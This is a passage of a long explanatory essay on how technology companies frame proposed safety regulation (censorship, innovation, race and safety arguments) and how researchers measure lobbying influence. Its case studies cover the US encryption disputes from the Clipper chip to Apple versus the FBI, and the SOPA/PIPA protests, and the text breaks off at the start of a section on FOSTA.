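# How technology companies frame safety regulation, and whether the framing changes laws and regulators

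## What framing is and why its effect is hard to prove

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects over others. Technology companies do it when a government proposes rules meant to protect the public from their products. Since the early 1990s, officials in the United States and Europe have sought such rules for encryption software, then for social media and most recently for artificial intelligence. Companies have replied that the rules would censor lawful speech, weaken security, slow research or give an advantage to a foreign rival. Some have also asked for rules, on the ground that their own technology is dangerous. Political scientists have long asked whether such arguments change what legislators pass and what regulators enforce. The question is hard to answer because companies that argue a great deal also have money, allies and sometimes the better argument.

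### Frames and wordings

The usual starting point is *Framing*, in which the communication scholar Entman (1993) writes that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Salient aspects are more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Someone who fully frames an issue defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. In Entman's example, American news organisations during the cold war treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A company that calls a law on harmful posts "censorship" similarly presents lost speech as the problem, the government as the cause and dropping the law as the remedy. This account omits the harm that led to the law, and Entman thought such omissions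 could matter as much as what a speaker includes.

Psychologists often use "framing" in a narrower sense. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under the same option, only 22 percent chose it.

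*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) calls such pairs equivalence frames because they state the same fact in two ways. Emphasis frames direct attention to different aspects of an issue. For example, Entman cites a survey finding that a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

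Companies mostly use emphasis frames when they talk about regulation, which makes the effect of framing hard to isolate. If two wordings state the same fact, any change in people's answers must come from the wording. But a lobbyist who stresses cost instead of safety gives the listener a different consideration, which may be both new and true. A senator who hears that a bill would bankrupt small firms, confirms it, and votes against the bill has responded to a reason. Some scholars therefore want the field to give up emphasis frames, whose effects they find hard to distinguish from the effect of simply bringing a topic to mind. Brugman sets out the reply that politicians and journalists rarely confine themselves to equivalent wordings, so studying only those would miss most of politics. Even "equivalent" wordings can carry information. A speaker who mentions the third of voters against a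 policy, and not the two-thirds in favour, hints at their own opinion of it.

### Four frames that companies use

The censorship frame is the argument that a rule on online services or software restricts lawful speech. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), the video announcing the end of fact-checking on Meta's American platforms, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said, "Governments and legacy media have pushed to censor more and more." He also spoke of Europe's "ever-increasing number of laws institutionalising censorship". Silicon Republic's *EU hits back at Zuckerberg’s claim of ‘censorship’ in Europe* (2025) reports that the EU rejected this description. The argument is strongest where a law punishes a platform for leaving up an illegal post but never for deleting a lawful one, because a cautious platform will then delete too much. Whether a particular law does this depends on its text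 and enforcement.

People who use the innovation frame argue that a rule will slow research, drive firms away or hurt small companies. In a March 2025 proposal for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, complained that American states had introduced 781 AI-related bills since January. "This patchwork of regulations risks bogging down innovation," the company wrote. It asked for preemption, a federal law or policy that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject.

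The race frame is the argument that a rule will let a rival country, usually China, take the lead. OpenAI used it in the same submission when it listed among China's strategic advantages "its ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". The reasoning is that states can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones, so the laws burden only the Americans. Anyone can check this claim state by state. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical paper, collects similar language from other companies that answered the White House, such as Google's description of a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". The paper warns that policymakers who treat AI leadership as a matter of national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

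Companies also use the safety frame, the argument that a technology is dangerous enough to need rules, but they seldom use it alone. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told US senators at one of the Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 that with "precision regulation" they "can mitigate the potential risks of AI without hindering innovation". She acknowledged the danger but argued for limited regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses the hearings, notes that by precision she meant rules for specific uses of AI and none for the technology itself.

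A company can also change its emphasis over time. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pleaded for AI regulation many times before his company asked for protection from state bills. The federal scheme in OpenAI's submission was "purely voluntary", which makes it harder to reconcile the two positions by saying that the company wanted one national rule in place of fifty state ones.

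### Three routes from a frame to a law

A frame could change policy through voters, through legislators, or through the regulators who write and enforce detailed rules.

The route through voters is the longest. A company must get its account of a bill into the news or pay to show it to people directly. Enough people must accept that account and keep believing it while opponents offer others. Legislators must then notice the change in opinion, through polls, letters or a lost election, and give it more weight than their other concerns. The effect stops if any step fails, so proof that an advertisement changed opinion does not prove that it changed a law.

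A company can take its framing directly to legislators without going through the public. Its staff meet legislators and their aides, testify at hearings and propose amendments. A frame may change what a legislator believes about the bill, or it may give one who already wanted to oppose the bill a respectable reason to do so in public. The second effect matters if it leads a wavering colleague to oppose the bill too, but it doesn't change anyone's private opinion.

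Regulators act both before and after legislators vote. In the US procedure called notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft rule and must consider public comments before it finalises the text, which gives companies a formal chance to argue their case. Agencies also choose which firms to investigate and how large a fine to seek, mostly out of public view. In the EU, the European Commission drafts the laws that the Parliament and the member states later vote on. A company that persuades the Commission during drafting may have no need to lobby afterwards. Dür (2008) notes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a researcher who studies only the later stage could see no lobbying and conclude that interest groups were ineffective.

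### Why getting one's way is weak evidence

Influence means that a group's preferences helped cause the outcome, which is a stronger claim than that the group liked the result. A company can denounce a bill as a gift to China, and the bill can then fail for unrelated reasons.

Money and access are the obvious alternative explanation for a firm's success. A firm that funds campaigns and meets ministers regularly might have won with another argument, or with none. Its size alone may be enough, since officials worry about where a large employer will invest next even if nobody raises the subject. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), a survey study in eight European polities, found that larger organisations reported more success even when they lobbied little.

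Opponents of new laws start with an advantage, because most bills in most legislatures fail for lack of time, votes or interest. A company that opposes every bill will therefore usually get the outcome it wants, and would have got it nearly as often by doing nothing.

Sometimes an issue moves up the political agenda because of a focusing event, which is a sudden and visible event that draws attention to it. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that OpenAI rated as at best on par with several American ones. A lawmaker who began to worry about China that spring may have been reacting to R1 rather than to anything a lobbyist said about it. Dan, Ihlen and Raknes (2019), in *Political Public Relations and Strategic Framing*, count crises and discoveries among the reasons lobbyists have so little control over how a debate is defined.

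The decision-maker may also have agreed with the company already. OpenAI's submission opens with a line from President Trump's own executive order about sustaining "America's global dominance". If the administration later adopted a policy in those terms, the similar wording would be weak evidence that OpenAI had persuaded it, because the company may have taken the language from the White House. A company can also help elect people who share its views, and a study that looks only for changed minds will miss that influence.

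Finally, a company's argument may be right even if it is self-interested. Suppose a draft law would be unenforceable against foreign developers. A competent legislative lawyer might notice this without help, in which case the company's warning changed nothing. If only the company noticed, it did have influence, but by supplying a fact, and a plain memo might have worked as well as talk of a race.

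For these reasons, a company's victory does not prove its influence. A defeat can also be misleading, because when rival groups lobby on the other side, a company that dislikes the final law may have prevented a much worse one.

### What the methods can separate

The most common way to measure success across many laws is preference attainment, which compares what a group asked for with what the final law contains. For example, a hypothetical firm might ask for four changes to a bill on AI products.

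| Request | In the final law? | Would lawmakers have done it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small companies | Yes | Yes |
| Allow an extra year to comply | Yes | Yes |
| Lower the maximum fine | Yes | No |
| Drop outside audits | No | No |

The firm gets three of the four changes it asked for, a score of 0.75. Lawmakers would have made two of those three anyway, so the firm's influence accounts for at most one change, the lower fine, or 0.25 of what it asked for. Another group could have won the lower fine. Even if the firm won it, a private meeting may have contributed more than anything the firm said about innovation, so the effect of framing lies somewhere between nothing and that one change.

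The firm can also change its score without changing the law. If it adds four hopeless demands to its list, its score falls to three out of eight, or 0.375. If it adds four things that the bill already contained, its score rises to seven out of eight, or 0.875. Its influence is the same in both cases. Dür raises the related problem that a group that wins a fifth of its points may have won every point it cared about. In the invented case, the lower fine might have mattered more to the firm than the other three requests together.

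The comparison also needs a baseline. On a strictness scale from 0 (no law) to 10, a company might prefer a light law at 2, the government might draft one at 8, and the final text might land at 5. Compared with the draft, the final text is three points closer to the company's preference. Compared with having no law, which was only two points from that preference, it is one point further away. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for this fallback, called the reversion point.

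Preference attainment can capture influence that passed through secret meetings or through an official's unspoken fear of losing investment, and researchers can apply it to enough laws to generalise. But it doesn't supply the last column of the table, which is what lawmakers would have done anyway. Nobody observes this, so researchers have to estimate it with statistical controls or by studying each decision closely.

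Software can do part of the work by comparing texts. *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (Klüver, 2009) proposed using it to estimate groups' positions from documents and compare them with the final policy, which makes it practical to study large samples. But word counts can mistake a shared subject for a shared position. For example, "the law must exempt small firms" and "the law must not exempt small firms" differ by one word. Two other political scientists, Bunea and Ibenskas, questioned the method's usefulness for research on lobbying, and Klüver (2015) defended it in *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research*. Researchers can also compare frames directly, by checking whether politicians come to describe an issue as lobbyists do. Finding out who borrowed from whom requires dates, and even when the order is clear, both sides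 may have been reacting to the same news.

Researchers use process tracing to look for that sequence, reconstructing a decision step by step from documents and interviews to see which cause was at work. Good evidence that a frame had an effect would be an official who held one view in March, heard the company's argument in April, repeated it in an internal memo in May and then amended the draft accordingly, with no election or scandal in between. Records are rarely this clear. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to their members, officials have reason to deny it, and when a document is missing, researchers may wrongly conclude that a cause was absent. The findings also depend on judgement. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that helped to stop a European compensation fund for oil spills, which it had vehemently opposed. The study still rated the forum as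 not particularly influential, because it had influenced only technical questions.

Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence that a frame caused an effect. Researchers describe the same bill to two randomly chosen groups, stressing lost jobs to one and children's safety to the other, and compare support. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in wealth, party and prior opinion, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the descriptions. With emphasis frames, this still doesn't show whether people were swayed by the presentation or by a consideration they had not thought of. Most such experiments also take place far from any legislature. Dan and colleagues want more of them to show participants competing frames, as real debates do, instead of a single unopposed frame. Researchers also cannot randomly choose which actual bills companies attack as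 censorship.

Because the weaknesses differ, Dür recommends combining methods. He expects process tracing to understate influence, because evidence for some steps is missing, and preference attainment to overstate it, because groups that were merely lucky are counted as powerful. Surveys that ask groups and observers who has influence are a further check, though they record reputations. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compares preference attainment with groups' estimates of their own influence and with their reputations, using a survey of 312 Swiss energy-policy stakeholders. Dür admits that it is unclear how to reconcile two methods that disagree about the same decision.

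## Encryption in the United States, 1993 to 2016

Between 1993 and 2016, the US government tried twice to guarantee itself a way to read encrypted data. It gave up both times after technology companies objected. The companies had money, good lobbyists and the support of most cryptographers. In the 1990s, it also helped them that almost nobody wanted to buy the government's product.

### How encryption works

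Encryption uses a secret value, called a key, to turn a message into text that nobody can read without the right key. Longer keys are harder to guess because each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

For most of the twentieth century, few people outside governments had the best encryption methods. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key encryption. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will open it, so strangers can write to each other securely without first sharing a secret. In end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message can't read it, even under a court order. Key escrow gets around this by having someone else keep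 a copy of the key, which police can obtain with a warrant.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government promised to buy many of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

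On 16 April 1993, President Bill Clinton's administration announced the alternative, a microchip called Clipper. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) describes a voluntary programme to improve telephone privacy "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other by the Treasury. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip then sent out its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its permanent key. An agent with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number, collect both halves of that chip's permanent key and use them to recover the temporary key. Any other eavesdropper would have to break Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key.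 A panel that the government convened judged Skipjack strong, but its design was secret, so other cryptographers could not check that judgment.

Industry objected within weeks. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, describes a statement in which 26 large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, questioned whether the plan was economically viable. Some firms feared that the government would later make the chip compulsory. Several also signed a letter with privacy groups about constitutional rights. Diffie objected on security grounds that public-key encryption had removed the need to trust a third party with the keys, and that escrow restored it. NIST asked for public comments and received 320, of which two were favourable. In a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan.

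The administration framed its encryption policy as a matter of safety. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) notes that "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals" could use encryption too. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a different weakness in 1994. The NSA had given him samples of a related device and permission to publish his results. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the block of key data passed a check, which was meant to stop people from using Skipjack while withholding the key. The check was only 16 bits long, so a random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could keep trying random blocks until one passed. The user could then encrypt calls with Skipjack without giving investigators a block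 they could use to recover the key.

The flaw let users block the government access that the system was designed to provide, though it did not expose their calls to eavesdroppers. The New York Times put the story on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met the government's basic design objective and would remain voluntary.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the chip's "final death blow". Blaze thinks the chip would have failed anyway and that his paper may have hastened its end. Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free, and the government's collection of keys would have been an obvious target for thieves. Sales figures support his view. Schulze (2017), in *Clipper Meets Apple vs. FBI*, cites a National Research Council estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 Clipper telephones, most of which went to the government.

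### Why the government dropped key escrow

The White House kept pursuing the idea after the chip failed. In July 1996 it proposed that private companies should hold the keys, and favoured a new name, key recovery. American law treated encryption as a munition, and firms could rarely get a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. In October the White House offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to key recovery.

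Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery technology, and it grew to more than fifty members. One founder was RSA Data Security, which sold encryption software. Its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the New York Times a year later that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". Some of the firms may well have worried more about lost sales than about lost privacy.

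In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin investigated why the government gave up in about 1997. They requested 55 interviews and obtained eleven, with former officials, industry figures and campaigners. They concluded that the decisive factor was industry's warning that customers abroad would not buy products to which American agencies held a key. That warning gained force in 1997, when the OECD, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow and the European Commission rejected it.

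Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said his committee also heard privacy arguments, but the industry arguments "could be heard more easily". This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of argument mattered, since the same officials were judging the same policy. Supporters of encryption in Congress seem to have reached a similar view. They increasingly presented their bills as good for markets instead of good for privacy, but none of those bills passed.

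William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, gave a further reason, related to intelligence, why the economic case appealed to officials. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he said, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli or Russian one "that we didn't know anything about".

It is less clear that the argument was true. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer at the start of the dispute, said that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought companies could have sold escrowed products in Turkey and left the keys with the Turkish authorities, but nobody relied on the NSA for market studies.

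The interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that their subjects had reputations to protect. Bidzos, for example, credited the lobbyists he had mobilised. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, was the only interviewee who played down industry's influence. He thought court rulings and public anger about privacy had more influence.

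### Export controls and code as speech

The export controls outlasted escrow. They also weakened encryption inside the United States, because some firms found it too expensive to make two versions of a product and sold the weak one everywhere. Industry argued against the controls using the innovation frame and a version of the race frame in which the rivals were foreign software firms. In 1993 a trade association, the Software Publishers Association, counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years.

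The count supported the main point, that foreigners could get encryption elsewhere, but it did not measure the quality or sales of those products. The loss estimate had such a wide range that it was little more than a guess. A 1996 National Research Council report, ordered by Congress, provided better support. It recommended that the government gradually relax the controls.

Individuals also challenged the export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. Under the rules, posting its source code online counted as exporting a munition and required a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. His lawyers argued that code is speech, and that the licence was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before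 publishing, which American courts seldom allow.

Opponents of encryption export controls argued in court that the controls were censorship, and one judge agreed. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's, and Patel ruled against those too, though the government obtained a stay while it appealed. A judge in Washington dismissed a similar suit by Phil Karn, an engineer, as a political question. The State Department had let Karn export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code.

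McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that the policy papers his committee sent to the president never mentioned these cases. That is good evidence that the speech argument did little to end escrow, but weaker evidence about its effect on the export controls, which lasted beyond his time on the committee. In May 1999 a panel of appeals court judges upheld Patel's ruling. Four months later the White House announced that it would remove virtually all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products, and the new rules followed in 2000.

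*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) attributes the change to pressure from industry, looser European controls, the court rulings and the growth of electronic commerce, without ranking them. The government began to loosen the controls in 1996 as part of its bargaining with industry, well before the appeals court ruled. Commercial pressure therefore probably mattered most, and foreign competition made it persuasive. The court rulings may have made the final step come sooner.

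### Apple and the FBI

In September 2014 Apple announced that it would encrypt the contents of iPhones by default and no longer hold the means to unlock them. James Comey, the director of the FBI, soon warned that investigators were losing access to evidence. In December 2015 attackers killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone used by one of them, Syed Farook, but did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

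On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would get around the iPhone's limit on passcode guesses. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that courts use when no other statute governs the matter. Abelson and colleagues note that an iPhone accepts a guess about every 80 milliseconds, so without the limit a machine could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

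The same day, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (Apple, 2016). He called the software a "backdoor" and compared it to "a master key, capable of opening hundreds of millions of locks". He also warned that a government with this power could next order Apple to build surveillance software. Criminals would switch to other tools, he wrote, so only law-abiding customers would lose protection. Zillman (2016), in *Apple’s Tim Cook Says the iPhone Encryption Debate Should Shift to Congress*, reports that a few days later Cook asked the government to leave the matter to legislators.

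Cook framed the dispute as being about every iPhone, while Comey framed it as being about one phone, one court order and fourteen deaths. Comey said that if the FBI did not follow the lead, "we can't look the survivors in the eye."

In the first major poll, more people sided with the FBI than with Apple. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* reports a survey of 1,002 adults, conducted from 18 to 21 February. Fifty-one percent thought Apple should unlock the phone, 38 percent thought it should not, and 11 percent gave no opinion. Republicans and Democrats answered almost identically, and even iPhone owners leaned slightly towards the FBI, by 47 percent to 43.

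The question's wording appears in Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016). Interviewers read out each side's main argument in random order, so respondents heard the kind of competing frames that Dan and colleagues want researchers to test. But as WGBH (2016) pointed out, Pew asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone, while the court had ordered Apple to help bypass its erase function. Pew tried no other wording, so the size of any effect from this wording is unknown. People who had heard a lot about the dispute answered much like people who had heard less, which suggests that a week of publicity had not persuaded many people to side with Apple.

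Schulze writes that later polls favoured Apple, but the article he cites, Elmer-DeWitt (2016), is weak evidence that opinion changed. It is dated 23 February, the day Pew's result made news, and contrasts that result with internet polls.

The case ended without a decision on the main question. In March the Justice Department dropped its demand in California because an outside party had found a way into the phone, which turned out to hold nothing valuable. A judge in Brooklyn had sided with Apple in a similar dispute, but no court ruled on the company's argument, which echoed Bernstein, that an order to write code was compelled speech.

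In April 2016 Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a draft of the Compliance with Court Orders Act. It would have required companies that received a court order to hand over data in readable form or provide the technical help to make it readable. Companies could not do this for messages they had no key to, so the bill would in effect have outlawed end-to-end encryption. The White House did not support the draft, and the senators never formally introduced it. R Street's *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021) describes a similar Senate bill of June 2020, which also failed to become law.

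The draft's failure is surprising if one expects a focusing event to change policy. An internal message from the intelligence community, published by the Washington Post in 2015, had predicted that the hostile mood in Congress "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack". San Bernardino was such an attack, and the public initially leaned towards the FBI, but no law followed. Apple's letter to its customers doesn't fully explain this, because many legislators already opposed backdoors. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) reports that the House voted overwhelmingly in June 2015, eight months before the letter, to deny funds for any attempt to require them.

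### How the arguments changed

Schulze compared the two disputes using 22 documents about Clipper and 42 about Apple and the FBI, including official statements, press coverage and congressional hearings. He found the documents by following references from one to others, then sorted the speakers by position, labelled their arguments and counted the labels.

The government's case had hardly changed in two decades. In 2016 its supporters still warned that encryption would cripple investigations and insisted that a warrant should give access to any communication. But officials now talked more about terrorists and child molesters, whereas in the Clipper debate they had stressed drug traffickers.

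Opponents had changed their arguments considerably. Schulze counted the claim that regulation would damage American business 21 times in the Clipper documents and once in the Apple documents, although the second set was almost twice as large. Apple and its allies talked instead about hackers, data theft and the danger to customers. The argument that the case concerned every phone, not just Farook's, came up 40 times. In the 1990s the dispute had mostly set privacy against security, but by 2016 the companies could claim to be defending security themselves.

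Schulze warns that the findings do not generalise. His method of collecting documents favours those that others mention often, and he does not report that a second person checked the labels. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 21 to 1. The difference in audience might explain part of it, since companies in the 1990s were lobbying officials about exports and Cook was addressing customers. Apple also still had a commercial motive. Jarvis and Martin think it fought in public partly because Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance had made foreign customers suspicious of American firms.

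### Whether the companies were right

*Keys Under Doormats*, published seven months before the order to Apple, is the fullest test of the companies' security argument. Its fifteen authors, including Blaze and Diffie, examined exceptional access, meaning any built-in way for police to read data that a system otherwise protects.

The main technical objection to key escrow in "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) is that it would undo forward secrecy. Modern messaging services create a new key for each exchange and then delete it, so a thief who steals a key today can't read last year's messages. Escrow requires someone to keep keys that open old messages. Many services also use a single key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone who obtained that key could forge messages as well as read them. A store of keys that opens everything would also attract the most capable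 thieves.

Abelson and colleagues support this with cases in which intruders abused lawful access systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the wiretapping features of a Vodafone switch to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. When the NSA tested telephone switches built to meet government wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one. Lawful access also creates a political problem, because if the United States can demand it, other governments can too. The British government was already asking for access, and British and European officials have since made similar demands over encrypted messaging.

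Comey answered that he wanted a "front door", governed by clear law, and that companies could reduce the risk by designing access in from the start. Abelson and colleagues replied that law enforcement had never published a specification that anyone could test. This is a fair complaint, but the lack of a specification also limited what they could prove. They showed that the known designs make systems less safe, but not that every possible design would, or that the added risk outweighs the crimes that police can't solve without access.

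Evidence on those crimes is thin. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years investigators would understand at most 40 percent of their wiretaps. Blaze reports that investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest official count when he wrote, and lost no evidence because of it. But those figures predate default encryption on phones, so they can't show that Comey was wrong. In 2021 Baker said the NSA's old warnings about criminals and terrorists were coming true.

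Apple exaggerated when it compared the software to a master key. The court had asked for software that would run only on Farook's phone, and iPhones accept system software only if Apple has digitally signed it, so a thief could not simply have loaded a stolen copy onto another phone. Cook's warning about precedent was much stronger. The FBI denied seeking one, but Schulze notes that Comey testified to having around 600 other iPhones to unlock. Repeated orders would have forced Apple to maintain the tool and keep signing new copies, and Abelson and colleagues point out that attackers have used other companies' signing keys to spread malware.

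### Whether the frame won or the facts did

The companies were largely right on the technical question, but that is probably not why they won. Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical criticism had at most a minor effect in the 1990s, because officials could accept that escrow was risky and still think the risk worth taking. Abelson and colleagues believe that a 1997 report, which many of them wrote, helped persuade policymakers. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the campaign group that coordinated the report, said it stopped the government from telling people, "we know what we're doing. Trust us." Dempsey and the report's writers have a stake in whether it made a difference.

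Practical facts affected the outcome more than technical ones. Few people wanted a Clipper telephone, foreign firms sold encryption regardless of American law, and in 2016 the FBI got into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone without Apple's help. None of this depended on framing. Framing did matter inside the government, where officials who had resisted the privacy argument accepted the argument about lost sales.

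The security argument also persuaded some people with strong reasons to resist it, including Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, who said in 2016 that "America is simply more secure with unbreakable end-to-end encryption". By then the companies were defending the status quo and needed only enough doubt in Congress to prevent a new law.

The government kept trying to read encrypted data after it lost the fight over key escrow. Snowden's documents describe an NSA programme called Bullrun, which included attempts to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption products without their users' knowledge. A British intelligence document from 2010 refers to a decade of such work, so it would have begun around the time the export controls fell.

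## Social media laws and the charge of censorship, 2012 to 2024

Opponents of the encryption rules had argued that code is speech, but this did little to end key escrow. The speech argument was more useful after 2010, when Congress began to consider which websites people could reach and what they could post. Congress dropped two copyright bills in 2012 during a protest against censorship. It passed a law on sex trafficking in 2018 despite much the same objection, and in 2024 it did not pass a children's safety bill that the Senate had approved 91 to 3. The European Union passed two large platform laws in the same years, and the companies relied mostly on the innovation frame there.

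### SOPA and PIPA

In September 2010 Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch introduced a bill to help the Justice Department shut down websites offering pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. Film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported it. The Chamber said piracy cost the American economy $58 billion a year and more than 370,000 jobs. The bill stalled, and two successors followed in 2011: the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House. Under SOPA the Justice Department could ask a court to order internet providers to stop directing users to a foreign piracy site. Search engines would have to remove links to the site, and payment and advertising companies would have to stop dealing with it.

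American law already required a company that hosts users' files to remove a pirated file when the copyright owner complained about it. The company did not have to look for other files or block whole sites. The best reason for calling the new bills censorship was that they acted on entire sites, so an order could remove lawful pages along with pirated ones.

To find out who first called the bills censorship, Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, collected 9,757 online stories about them, following links from one story to the next until they found no more. They measured each site's prominence by the number of links to it, read the important stories and talked to participants. The technology site Techdirt used the word "censor" in a headline on 20 September 2010, the day the first bill made news. The Electronic Frontier Foundation,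 which had supported Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code, publicised a letter from 87 internet engineers who feared that the bill would fragment the system that turns site names into addresses. Campaigners on the right set up Don't Censor the Net and worked with Demand Progress, a group on the left.

A consumer electronics trade group opposed the first bill within two weeks, and venture capitalists wrote to Congress in June 2011 to object. But the big internet firms became prominent only in mid-November 2011, when Google, Facebook, Twitter and others sent Congress a joint letter. By then, activists had been talking about censorship for fourteen months. Over the whole period, Techdirt received 337 links, the Electronic Frontier Foundation 315 and Google 64.

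This evidence suggests that the companies joined an argument other people had built, but it covers only public web pages. Benkler and colleagues did not study emails, private meetings or posts on social networks, so Google's lobbyists could have worked on Congress from the start without attracting any links. The study is therefore much better evidence of who made the frame than of who used it on legislators in private.

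The companies' larger contribution was access to their users. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia blacked out its English pages for a day, as did thousands of other sites, including Reddit. Google stayed online but linked to a petition from its home page. Wikipedia reported that eight million people used its tool to look up their representatives, though it could not tell how many then called them. The investigative news organisation ProPublica had been recording where members of Congress stood, and it published the change in their positions in *SOPA Opera Update*.

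| Position on SOPA or PIPA | Before the blackout | Early the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | No such category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

At least six co-sponsors withdrew that day, and ProPublica found nobody who came out in support. Congressional leaders soon postponed both bills indefinitely. The number of undecided members fell by 97, while the number of supporters fell by 15, so the blackout seems mainly to have made silent members take a side. Nguyen says in *SOPA Opera*, his account of building the tally, that politicians don't need to take a hard position on minor issues before a vote. The tally's categories are also rough. Senator Ben Cardin said he would not vote for PIPA as written, but ProPublica still listed him as a supporter because he remained a co-sponsor.

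The bills were in trouble before the blackout. Senator Ron Wyden had placed a hold on each Senate version, and on 14 January the White House, answering petitions with more than 50,000 signatures, announced that it did not support the legislation. Even so, 70 new opponents in a single day is unusually clear evidence that a protest moved legislators. It's harder to say how much the word "censorship" contributed, because a flood of calls gives members a reason to back away from a bill whatever the callers say. Some members did adopt the frame. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera* records that Representative Earl Blumenauer condemned "the proposed censorship of PIPA and SOPA" and the harm to start-ups in Oregon. But he was blacking out his own website at the time, so he may already have been convinced.

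Both sides exaggerated. Wikipedia's notice warned that the legislation "could fatally damage the free and open Internet", but British courts have ordered providers to block piracy sites since 2011 without such damage. The narrower warning that lawful material would be blocked was sound. In October 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system cut users off from Google Drive for several hours. Julian Sanchez of the libertarian Cato Institute detailed the flaws in the supporters' $58 billion figure two weeks before the blackout, and his article spread through Techdirt and Reddit.

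### FOSTA

Six years later, the speech argument was used in a dispute involving more sympathetic victims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that Wyden had helped to write, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Backpage, a classified advertising site, relied on it when young women sued over advertisements that traffickers had used to sell them when they were children. A federal appeals court ruled for Backpage in 2016. In January 2017, Senate investigators reported that the site had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person being sold was a child.

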